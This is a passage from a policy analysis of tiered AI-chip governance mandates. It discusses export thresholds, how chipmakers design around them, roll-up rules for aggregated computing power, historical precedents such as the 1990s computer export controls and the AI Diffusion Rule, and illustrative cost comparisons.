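Japan's 2009 reform seems to offer a test of smaller steps, because it cut the typical width of a weight class from 250 kg to about 120 kg. The estimated weight gain at each boundary for ordinary cars fell from 52–147 kg to 50–92 kg. But Ito and Sallee caution that they assume no car moves up more than one class, so narrower classes automatically produce lower estimates. Some cars in their data gained enough weight to move up two. The government also introduced a subsidy that year with the same weight classes, which makes the periods harder to compare.

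For chips, the larger difficulty is that a maker can't install part of a feature, such as a third of a secret key. An owner's duties are easier to divide. A law could, for example, set the number of location checks per year at TPP ÷ 400, which gives 12 for a chip at 4,800 and about 40 for an H100. Lowering a chip's TPP by 100 would then spare its owner only one check every four years, too little to justify designing around the rule.

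The United States takes this approach with cars. Since 2012, its fuel-economy target has varied smoothly with a car's footprint, the area between its wheels. A smooth rule has no boundary to build to, but it gives every maker a slight reason to change the footprint, whereas a stepped rule gives a reason only to makers whose products are close to a step. Ito and Sallee's theory suggests that a duty should vary less with a measure if companies can easily change it. TPP is easy to reduce, so this is an argument for modest differences between tiers. But the argument applies only in part, because their model assumes the measure is separate from the harm, and a chip's speed is part of what makes it risky.

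### A review band below the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by monitoring chips just under its threshold. It requires advance notice under the NAC exception, which a bureau statement describes as applying to chips with performance "just below the restricted threshold."

The three data-center chips show the weakness of this. Nvidia put them below the review band. A chip the size of the H20 with a TPP of 4,790 would have been twice as fast as the H20, but its density of about 5.9 would have put it just inside the band. Nvidia presumably thought that a slower chip it could certainly sell was worth more than a faster one that officials might stop.

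A review band should work better for feature requirements, because a maker whose chip fails the review would have to add a feature rather than lose a market. A drafter could require makers to notify the regulator of any planned chip within 15% below a boundary, and let the regulator move the chip into the higher tier if its memory or connections make it as useful as chips above the boundary. If the notice costs $20 per chip, hardly any makers will cut performance to avoid it.

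The review has to happen before the maker finishes the design. An export official can stop shipments with a letter, as happened to the H20, but a meter can't be added to a finished chip. Waiting also gives buyers time to stockpile. The bureau gave this as a reason for not delaying its 2022 controls by six months, and chipmakers would need much longer than that to change their silicon. The drafter should set a deadline for the regulator's answer and make the answer binding, so that a maker doesn't invest in a design and then learn that it belongs in a higher tier.

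### Rules on splitting a chip

A designer can also divide a system's performance among more chips without reducing the total. The B30A would have done something close to this, since two B30As contain as many processor dies as one B300. The export rule counts all the processing units in one package together, so a maker can't treat each die as a separate chip, but the rule doesn't stop the maker from selling the dies in separate packages.

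Designers can avoid the limit on performance density, the official remedy, in two ways. They can keep a chip below a TPP of 1,600, where the limit starts to apply, as Nvidia did when it slowed the L4's die to make the L2. They can also lower the density by leaving silicon idle. The H20 has a density of only 2.9 because Nvidia kept the H100's full die and switched off most of its arithmetic capacity. That wastes expensive silicon, but Nvidia evidently found it cheaper than designing another chip.

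A mandate could instead treat packages as one chip if the maker sells them for use together over fast links. The drafter would have to define "together" carefully, or every server with eight GPUs would count as a single chip.

### Features that follow the design down

Boundary chips tend to share silicon with faster ones, so the most promising remedy is to require every product made from a die to contain the hardware features that the fastest product from that die must have. If the H100 must have a meter, the H800 and H20 would contain the same meter, although owners of the slower chips might never have to switch it on.

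This shrinks the notch. Suppose $400 of the $600 pays for designing and building the meter. The maker spends that on every chip from the die, so slowing one down saves only the other $200. Subtracting the $100 cost of a slower version leaves $100, which reduces the range of chips worth moving from 333 TPP to 67. If officials later decide that a slower chip matters, they can require its owner to turn the feature on.

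The maker could still avoid the requirement by designing a separate die. If that costs $500 million, it adds $500 per chip for a maker that sells a million chips, which isn't worthwhile, but only $100 per chip for one that sells 5 million. The law also has to define which dies count as the same design, or a maker could change a few circuits and claim a new design. Makers routinely switch off defective units, so the test should use the fastest version on sale, not a theoretical chip with every unit working. A maker that plans to release a faster version later would have to build the governance hardware into the first version.

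Buyers who distrust a meter may also distrust one that is switched off, so this remedy does little to prevent lost sales. Also, because the RTX PRO 6000 shares its silicon with the RTX 5090, a hardware feature required of the professional card would end up in gaming PCs. That seems acceptable for a key store of a few hundred thousand transistors, but the drafter should probably require a usage meter only in dies that the maker also sells in data-center products above the top boundary, which today would exempt the gaming cards.

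## When many mid-range chips are joined

A mandate that sets requirements by each chip's performance can miss a buyer who joins enough mid-range chips to match a top-tier cluster. Each chip may have the features its tier requires, yet together they can train the same model as a smaller number of H100s.

### How many chips it takes

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The developer's chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

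chips needed = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million)

An H100 has a dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the developer needs about 146,000 of them. An H20 reaches 148 trillion, so the same run needs about 978,000 H20s.

The table compares the two clusters, using Nvidia's specifications for power and memory. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, so the last row assumes $25,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an H20.

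| | H100 cluster | H20 cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 146,000 | 978,000 | 6.7 |
| Servers with eight chips each | 18,300 | 122,000 | 6.7 |
| Power for the chips alone | 102 MW | 391 MW | 3.8 |
| Total memory | 11.7 million GB | 93.8 million GB | 8.0 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 490 million GB/s | 3.9 billion GB/s | 8.0 |
| Cost of the chips | $3.7 billion | $11.7 billion | 3.2 |

Electricity is a small part of the extra cost of using H20s. They use about 690 million more kilowatt-hours over the 100 days, which adds $55 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chips themselves cost $8 billion more. It is harder to find a site that can supply the well over 400 MW needed once cooling and the rest of the servers are included.

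Networking is a bigger difficulty. If each copy of the model occupies the same number of chips in both clusters, the H20 cluster runs 6.7 times as many copies. Each copy handles less text per step but still has to send a full set of gradients. Each H20 therefore needs a network connection roughly as fast as an H100's, and the developer has to buy nearly seven times as many. Breakdowns also become more frequent. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate per chip, the H100 cluster would stop about every 21 minutes and the H20 cluster about every 3 minutes.

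A cluster with enough H20s to match the H100s in training has eight times their memory bandwidth, so it would be far better at running finished models for a few users at once. A total measured only in TPP does not reflect this advantage.

A developer who can buy H100s has no reason to join many H20s instead, since an H20 would have to cost only about $3,700 to match the H100's price per unit of arithmetic. Chinese developers may not be able to buy H100s, but the supply of H20s would still limit them. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in one quarter of 2025 would be about 380,000 chips at the assumed price, so one buyer would have needed the whole supply for nearly eight months.

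The H20 is also a fairly easy case for a regulator. The training run needs about 2.3 billion TPP in total, whichever chips provide it. A developer using chips at 11,990 TPP, just under the illustrative top boundary, needs only 193,000 of them, 32% more than with H100s. Aggregation is most worrying for chips like these, which are also the ones designers have a reason to make.

### A roll-up rule

One remedy is a roll-up rule, under which every chip at a group of linked sites must meet a higher tier's duties once the chips' combined TPP exceeds a set total. To choose the total, a drafter can turn the earlier calculation around:

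aggregate TPP = 16 × operations ÷ (0.4 × seconds × 10^12)

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 100 days takes about 46 million TPP. Over six months it takes only about 25 million, the equivalent of 1,600 H100s or 10,600 H20s. These totals assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains with 8-bit arithmetic needs about half as much, because the chips perform twice as many operations at the same TPP. The drafter therefore has to decide how long a training run the rule should cover and whether to assume developers have the skill to train in 8-bit.

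The limit on total TPP also creates a notch for operators. Suppose the limit is 25 million TPP and the extra duties cost $100 per chip each year. An operator with 10,500 H20s who adds another 100 would pay $1.06 million a year, because the duties apply to all 10,600 chips. The operator might stop at 10,500 or put the next 100 in a separate company. A rule could make this jump less abrupt by requiring notice at 80% of the limit and allowing some months to comply after that. It should also count the chips of companies under common control together.

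A limit on how many chips a country receives can still allow enough for the 5 × 10^26 run. The Federal Register text of January 2026 sets conditions for the easier review of chip exports to China. One is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to those customers, 500,000 could go to China. That is more than three times the number needed for the run, and the condition doesn't stop one buyer from joining them.

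### How nuclear rules add small amounts

Governments have long graded the protection of nuclear material by quantity. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, uses three categories. These are its main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
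| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

For storage during international transport, Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a barrier with few entrances. Category I also requires vetted staff, and guards in close contact with a response force.

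The categories of nuclear material depend on both type and amount, much as a roll-up rule depends on the type and number of chips. But uranium enriched to less than 20% never reaches Category I in any amount, because nobody can readily make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Computing power has no such natural cutoff, but a drafter still needs to set one to avoid counting phones. A TPP of 1,600, where the illustrative first tier starts, would be reasonable.

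The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules show how to add different materials. For its top category, it uses this formula, in which the uranium-235 must be in uranium enriched to 20% or more:

grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A total of 5,000 grams or more requires the strictest protection. A site with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium has two Category II amounts, but the formula gives 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 grams, so the strictest requirements apply. TPP can similarly be used to combine different chips into one total.

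The commission counts material at "any site or contiguous sites" under one licensee's control, so someone who keeps 4 kg of highly enriched uranium-235 at each of two distant sites stays below the threshold at both. That is tolerable for nuclear material because a thief would have to raid both sites and bring the material together. But chips in distant buildings can work on one model without being moved, and low-communication training makes this easier. A chip rule therefore has to add up the chips at all sites that share work, even when they are far apart.

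Chip tiers differ from nuclear material categories in two other ways. The nuclear categories mainly guard against theft, which a facility's owner usually wants to prevent too, but under a chip mandate the owner may be the one who understates the total. The better parallel for that problem is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check governments' accounts by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The second difference is that a nuclear facility can add guards and fences as its stock grows without changing the uranium, while a chip owner can't add a missing circuit to a chip.

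### The US remote-access rule

The closest existing rule for chips is one the United States put into force on 19 November 2026. It adds up computing power and requires people and companies to get a licence above a set total, but it doesn't require new features in the chips. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

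A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because chips installed there have not left the country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

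#### What the total includes

The count covers only the computing power that the restricted companies receive, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center with 100,000 H100s is below the threshold if it rents 700 of them to Chinese firms, while one with 800 H100s is above it if it rents them all to Chinese firms.

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware. It takes 758 H100s (95 servers of eight), 334 B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s to exceed it. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 5,070 H20s:

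12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,068

But H20s may not count. The rule adds up chips in the listed export classes, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both 3A090 bands. On that reading, a Chinese company could rent 50,000 H20s in Malaysia without adding to the total. About 6,200 of the much weaker L4s would reach the threshold, because the L4 is in band a. The bureau can tell individual companies that they need a licence, and might do so here. A roll-up rule meant to catch mid-range chips should count every chip above its floor, whatever its export class.

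The threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and about 53 years to perform 5 × 10^26. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the January 2025 rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer. But that allowance applied to each calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), so a buyer could have accumulated about 80 million TPP in three years. The new rule counts the access a data center provides, so chips from earlier years still count.

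The bureau also says a 2023 restriction already applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. If a Chinese firm rents 200 of the 300 H100s in a small data center, it uses well under 12 million TPP, but the supplier may still need a licence.

#### Linked sites and separate customers

Data centers are "linked" if physical or digital connections let them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, a Chinese developer might rent 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from one operator. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies. If the sites are independent, each provides only 6.3 million.

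It is unclear how much two sites must share to count as linked. An operator might argue that two sites aren't linked because they share jobs but don't replicate data. A drafter could avoid this argument by treating sites as linked if they can work on the same training run, whatever else they share.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether separate restricted customers count toward one total. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s at one site, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they do. The rule's use of the plural "companies" suggests adding their computing power together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power by customer group across linked sites, which would miss the combined total. Combining only customers that are related or working on the same model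 makes sense if the rule is meant to cover large training runs, but combining all of them makes sense if it is meant to limit a country's access to computing power.

The total also covers indirect access. A customer from an unrestricted country counts if it trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to such a company. A data center may therefore have to ask what its customers do for their own customers.

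#### Changes after the sale

If a data center buys 2,000 H100s for a German customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, the bureau treats the change of customer as a new transfer, even though the chips stay on the same racks. The operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Jones Day notes that suppliers have to warn buyers of this when a shipment doesn't itself need a licence.

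Data centers that already served restricted companies on a large scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. The rule doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers this duty, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million threshold. Access used only for a commercial recommender system, such as an online shop's product suggestions, is exempt if the exporter reports it. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to require a licence after 90 days even for these systems.

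#### How officials find out, and what is still open

The rule relies on company records to establish the total. Suppliers have to collect information about how a foreign data center screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. For the five newly controlled countries, suppliers that use the exception for US-headquartered buyers must also file monthly reports. These reports list each product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a separate National Law Review (2026) article. They would give officials the start of an inventory, but only as of the date of each sale.

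The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, though companies must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the main issues for industry to raise.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that the bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The bill hasn't become law. A drafter who wants a roll-up rule to survive a court challenge should ask Congress for explicit authority to regulate chips by how their owners combine them.

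### What a count needs from mid-range chips

Mid-range chips need device identity at a minimum. If every chip has a key and a registry entry with its owner and site, a regulator can add up the chips' TPP without relying on invoices. A certificate from the maker also proves each chip's model, so an operator can't register 5,000 H100s as H20s.

Verifying each chip's identity doesn't show which chips are together. An operator with 20,000 H20s in one building in Tokyo could register half of them to an affiliate in Osaka without moving them. The operator and its affiliate would each report about 24 million TPP, just under a limit of 25 million, and all 20,000 signatures would still be valid.

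A timed location check would expose this lie. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so a chip there can't answer a server in Osaka in less than 2.7 milliseconds, whereas a chip in Osaka could. The rule should therefore count all of an owner's chips together unless the owner proves that some are elsewhere. A chip that stops replying would also stay in the total until its owner accounts for it. Otherwise an owner could shrink the total by disconnecting chips from the verifier.

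But location doesn't show whether two sites are linked. The Osaka chips might be in Osaka and still exchange gradients with Tokyo every few seconds. To detect that, a regulator needs information about the network. The network cards and switches could sign records of which devices exchange data, or an inspector could examine the cables, the contracts for long-distance fibre and the software that assigns jobs. Signed records from the AI chips alone would be incomplete, because traffic between servers passes through the network cards.

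No chip feature finds chips that aren't in the registry, such as smuggled ones or those made before the mandate, but power use can help reveal them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use. If an operator declares 5,000 H20s, which draw about 2 MW, but its site draws 10 MW, an inspector has a good reason to visit.

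Power is a poor substitute for a chip count. Chips drawing 4 MW could be 10,000 H20s with a combined TPP of 24 million, or 5,700 H100s with 90 million. The bureau's guidance of May 2025, which told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW, had the same weakness. Registry entries and power readings work better together, because the registry gives the type of chip and the power reading puts an upper bound on how many unregistered chips could also be running.

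### Duties that can start when the total is crossed

By the time an operator crosses the aggregate threshold, its chips are already installed, so the requirements must be ones it can meet using those chips or the building that houses them.

| Higher-tier duty | What can be added later | What the chip must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A firmware update, or visits by inspectors | A secret key for the firmware check; nothing for visits |
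| Stronger protection against tampering | Seals and cameras on the racks | Nothing, but seals don't protect a key from a flaw in the chip |
| Usage metering | A weak meter in firmware, or an auditor who compares job records with power use | Performance counters for the firmware meter; dedicated circuits for a trusted one |
| Interconnect restriction | Slower switches or fewer cables between groups of servers, with inspections | Nothing, if the limit is in the network |

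If a chip lacks a unique key, an inspector can put a numbered seal on each server, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. This works for a few regularly visited sites but not for thousands, which is another reason to require chip identity in the first tier.

Metering is the hardest duty to apply to mid-range chips in aggregate. Rules could require a dormant meter in every mid-range chip in case its owner later joins 10,000 of them, but most buyers never will, and no maker has a trusted meter ready. It seems better to place this duty on the operator. Once the combined total of its chips crosses the threshold, the operator would face the same record-keeping and audits as an owner of top-tier chips without trusted meters, and would also install a sealed power meter that the regulator can read. Records and power readings are weaker evidence than a trusted meter provides, so audits should be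 more frequent at a site with 100,000 mid-range chips than at one whose chips have trusted meters.

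## Whether another tier is worth its complexity

Each part of a mandate that combines several chip tiers with a roll-up rule for large sites takes work to administer. Makers must classify their products, officials must settle disputes over classification, and customs officers must learn the categories. Another tier is worth adding only if it brings enough computing power under a useful check to justify this work.

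### What an extra boundary costs, and who pays

A mandate with a single cutoff already needs a registry, a verifier and a certificate for each chip. The extra complexity of another tier is what its boundary adds to these.

| Cost | Who pays first | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying products | Designers, factories and server makers | Products with a performance close to the line |
| Separate firmware and certification | Makers, and the office that reviews their applications | Designs sold in more than one tier |
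| Checks and audits | Regulators and chip owners | Chips that have to pass a check |
| Disputes at the line | Makers and regulators | Terms open to argument, such as "logic die" |
| Training | Customs agencies, exporters and buyers | Categories that staff have to tell apart |
| Updates | Regulators, then every company that has to reclassify its products | The speed at which chips improve |

No government appears to have published an estimate for any of these rows. The closest is the Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate for the Chip Security Act, which has one set of duties for one class of chips.

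Past rules at least show who has to do the work. CSIS found that the 2025 due-diligence rule for chip factories placed the heaviest burden on the factories, which have to collect, verify and report data about their customers' chips. The easier review of chip exports to China since January 2026 comes with a long list of conditions. According to the Federal Register, one is that the exports won't divert factory capacity from chips for American customers, which a customs officer can't verify by inspecting a shipment.

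Certification can be cheaper if officials approve designs instead of shipments. Burga notes that notices for each shipment under the existing NAC exception have been cumbersome for the bureau and industry, and proposes a single approval for all identical chips. Because the bureau is short of money and staff, Burga would leave the testing to chipmakers, which shifts the cost to them.

Device identity reduces some of these burdens, because an inspector who can power up a card can read its tier from the certificate instead of working out its TPP.

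### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried a similar tiered scheme before. It graded computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and countries by risk. From January 1996 it had four country tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to send computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users in those countries, or computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users. Between those speeds, the exporter decided whether the buyer was civilian, and so whether a licence was needed.

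Several computers then reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before exporting computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in tier 3. If any reviewing agency objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a tier 3 country.

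Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined the results in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). Commerce handled 938 notices in the first 13 months. Agencies let 828 exports go ahead, objected to 101, and returned 9 notices as incomplete. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters withdrew their applications and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

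The notices had some value. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received such computers without a licence, when only the exporter had judged whether those buyers were safe. Commerce replied that the nine cases were a small share of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed but thought they showed that the process could identify suspect buyers.

The checks after delivery went worse. Exporters reported 390 computers in the first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. It checked 1 of the 191 computers in China and about half of those elsewhere.

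China refused all checks until it reached an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998, so 105 computers could not be checked. Another 82 went to China after the arrangement but without the Chinese end-user certificate required for a visit, because Commerce didn't make exporters obtain one until 1999. The arrangement was also weak. GAO testified to the Senate in May 2000 that China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that its own ministries do the checking, and allowed no check more than six months after a computer arrived.

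All 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. This was limited evidence of compliance, because the checks confirmed where a computer was but couldn't reliably establish what it was doing, which Energy Department officials told GAO a user could easily conceal. One check that Commerce hadn't yet finished found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

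Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. It couldn't give GAO an example of another check it had missed because of them, or an analysis of when they would become impossible. But the backlog did grow. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that it stood at about 700 in January 2002, and that some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to be worth controlling.

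### Why the thresholds kept moving

The licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose five times in 30 months:

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. Officials said computers at the old levels had become too widely available to control, but in practice they relied on makers' forecasts. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explains that industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the government set the new line at 28,000.

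GAO objected that nobody had established what the controls were supposed to protect. The law required the president to report on all military uses of computers up to a new threshold. The August 2000 report covered 22 such uses, while an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172. GAO criticized the next two threshold increases on similar grounds in *Inadequate Justification for Relaxation of Computer Controls* (2001) and *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002).

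Even a well-justified threshold would have missed clusters built from ordinary uncontrolled computers. By 1999, people had built such clusters with up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 threshold. GAO concluded that a system for controlling individual machines was ineffective. A roll-up rule is meant to fix the same weakness for AI chips.

The scheme has nevertheless lasted, which suggests that a tier is easier to create than to remove. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), but it kept the country tiers. As of July 2026, federal regulations in the official online edition (eCFR) still required exporters to report fast computers they send to "Computer Tier 3".

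### What the old controls imply for chip features

The 1990s scheme graded the paperwork for a sale, not the functions inside a computer, so it doesn't show whether attestation or location checks would work. It is more useful as evidence of how many checks officials can make. If Commerce managed 104 visits in a year, it could not have visited hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Timed location replies make a check take much less work, though officials still need a way to deal with an owner who doesn't answer.

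GAO's 2000 report listed tagging and remote monitoring among 12 ideas for improving the controls. Officials and industry representatives warned that such a system needed the user's cooperation, might drive away customers worried about privacy, couldn't show what the computer was doing, and was open to tampering. A signed reply from a chip addresses part of the tampering objection, but the other three still apply.

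Raising a feature threshold has different consequences from raising the licence thresholds of the 1990s. Once a computer fell below the licence line, anyone in tier 3 could buy it without a licence, but a chip that falls below a metering line still has a meter, which the regulator could switch back on. Because owners can't add missing hardware later, it makes sense to start a hardware requirement at a fairly low performance level and relax the owner's duties if they prove unnecessary.

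Some experts suggested that GAO consider updating the threshold automatically, based on sales figures or the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. An official objected that a threshold based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

Whether a threshold for AI chips should rise over time probably depends on the tier. The lowest tier's threshold exists mainly to exclude phones and small devices, so it can rise as ordinary products get faster. The threshold for metering should change only when there is evidence about what amount of computation matters. Otherwise the H100 would become exempt from metering just because newer chips were faster, even though it could do the same work as before.

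### The AI Diffusion Rule

The second precedent is the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that graded countries and quantities. Eighteen close allies could receive advanced chips with few limits, arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out, and most of the world fell in between. The national caps and the yearly allowances for each company applied to this middle group. Larger projects needed "validated end user" approval, which had a universal and a national version. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* also lists three new licence exceptions, changes to two existing ones, and a control on the weights of advanced AI models.

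CSIS doubted that the bureau could run this system. The bureau would have needed an up-to-date record of each country's remaining quota, and it relied on buyers to report how much of their own allowance they had used. CSIS expected companies to apply before their deals were final to hold a place in the queue.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department objected to its "burdensome new regulatory requirements" (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). It also said the rule would harm American innovation and create tension with countries relegated to "second-tier" status (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union were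 outside the favoured group (Mondaq, *Throwing Away The Toaster*).

Formal rescission came 18 months later, with the remote-access rule of November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, that rule describes its predecessor as never enforced. The replacement is simpler in some ways, but it is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review.

The gap also created uncertainty about an older licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another, so when the bureau stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement remained in force (Holland & Knight, 2026). The bureau did not confirm that it still applied until 31 May 2026, a year later, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

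The rule never operated, so none of this tests how well tiers work. The diplomatic objection has little force against performance tiers, which don't rank allies, and a feature requirement without quotas gives nobody a reason to queue. The objection to regulatory burden does apply to performance tiers, as does the drafting lesson that a government should be able to withdraw one tier without putting the rest of the law in doubt.

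### Three mandates on one invented market

The figures below illustrate the trade-off, but they are all invented, and a drafter should replace them with estimates from chipmakers.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Mid-range chips sold in a year | 2 million, with a TPP of 4,000 each |
| Top chips sold in a year | 1 million, with a TPP of 16,000 each |
| Lower and upper boundaries | TPP of 1,600 and 12,000 |
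| Basic set: identity and attestation | $20 per chip |
| Full set: the basic set plus location verification and metering | $600 per chip |
| Running one boundary | $10 million a year |
| Top sales that move just below the upper boundary | 20% |

The last row represents 200,000 sales to buyers who refuse a meter and, under the high cutoff and the tiered mandate, take a slower version of the chip at just under 12,000 TPP. The low cutoff has no upper boundary to move below, so the calculation assumes that those buyers accept the full set of features.

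| | One high cutoff | One low cutoff | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | $480 million | $1,800 million | $524 million |
| Running the boundaries | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $490 million | $1,810 million | $544 million |
| Computing power that is identifiable | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Computing power that is locatable and metered | 55% | 100% | 55% |

With two tiers, 800,000 top chips at $600 each and 2.2 million other chips at $20 each cost a total of $524 million. The top chips provide 12.8 billion of the 23.2 billion total TPP, or 55%.

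The totals leave out what the slower chips cost their makers and buyers. For the low cutoff, they also leave out how much the 200,000 reluctant buyers would dislike a compulsory meter, and any sales delayed while makers finish it. These omissions partly offset one another, but they could be larger than the cost of the features.

Using two tiers costs $54 million more than using the high cutoff alone and makes another 10.4 billion TPP identifiable, at about $5 per 1,000 TPP. Going from two tiers to the low cutoff costs a further $1,266 million and makes the same 10.4 billion TPP locatable and metered, at about $122 per 1,000 TPP. The extra tier is therefore worth its cost to a government that would pay more than $5 per 1,000 TPP to make chips identifiable but less than $122 to make them locatable and metered as well.

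### Where the ranking changes

To find the turning points, we assume the government would pay up to $10 to make 1,000 TPP identifiable, and up to $100 more to make it locatable and metered. At those rates, the basic set is worth $40 to the government on a mid-range chip.

| Share of top sales that moves | Cost of identifying another 1,000 TPP | Highest basic-set cost at which two tiers beat the high cutoff | Cost of locating and metering another 1,000 TPP |
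|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.25 | $35 | $144 |
| 20% | $5.19 | $43 | $122 |
| 50% | $4.29 | $52 | $103 |
| 80% | $3.75 | $59 | $92 |

More migration makes the basic tier better value, because each chip that moves has three times the TPP of a mid-range chip but costs the same to identify. Migration also strengthens the case for the low cutoff. Once about 56% of top sales have moved, locating and metering the rest costs less than $100 per 1,000 TPP, and the low cutoff becomes the best of the three.

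At 20% migration, the high cutoff becomes the better choice if the basic set costs more than $43, which could easily be the case for a small maker with its own chip design. With the basic set at $20, the high cutoff becomes better only if running the second boundary costs more than $60 million a year, six times the assumed $10 million. Administrative costs alone are therefore unlikely to rule out the second tier in this market.

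The case for or against a middle tier with location checks is less clear-cut. Suppose the tier starts at a TPP of 4,800, its boundary costs $10 million a year, and following up failed checks costs $10 per chip. It would cover only the 200,000 slowed-down chips, since the mid-range chips are below 4,800. It would cost $12 million to cover 2.4 billion TPP, or $5 per 1,000 TPP, and would raise the locatable share from 55% to 66%. But if only 2% of top sales moved into it, the cost would be about $43 per 1,000 TPP, and if none did, the government would spend $10 million on an empty tier.

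### A softer fall at the top and a new line at the bottom

The high cutoff would make 67% of the market's computing power identifiable if no sales moved below it. If a fifth of top sales shifted to chips slowed down to fall below the cutoff, that share would drop to 55%, because those chips would lose every feature. With two tiers, the same chips would keep identity and attestation, so all the computing power would stay identifiable. Officials could still count the chips toward a roll-up total or add location checks through firmware. But the metered share would fall as much as it does under the high cutoff.

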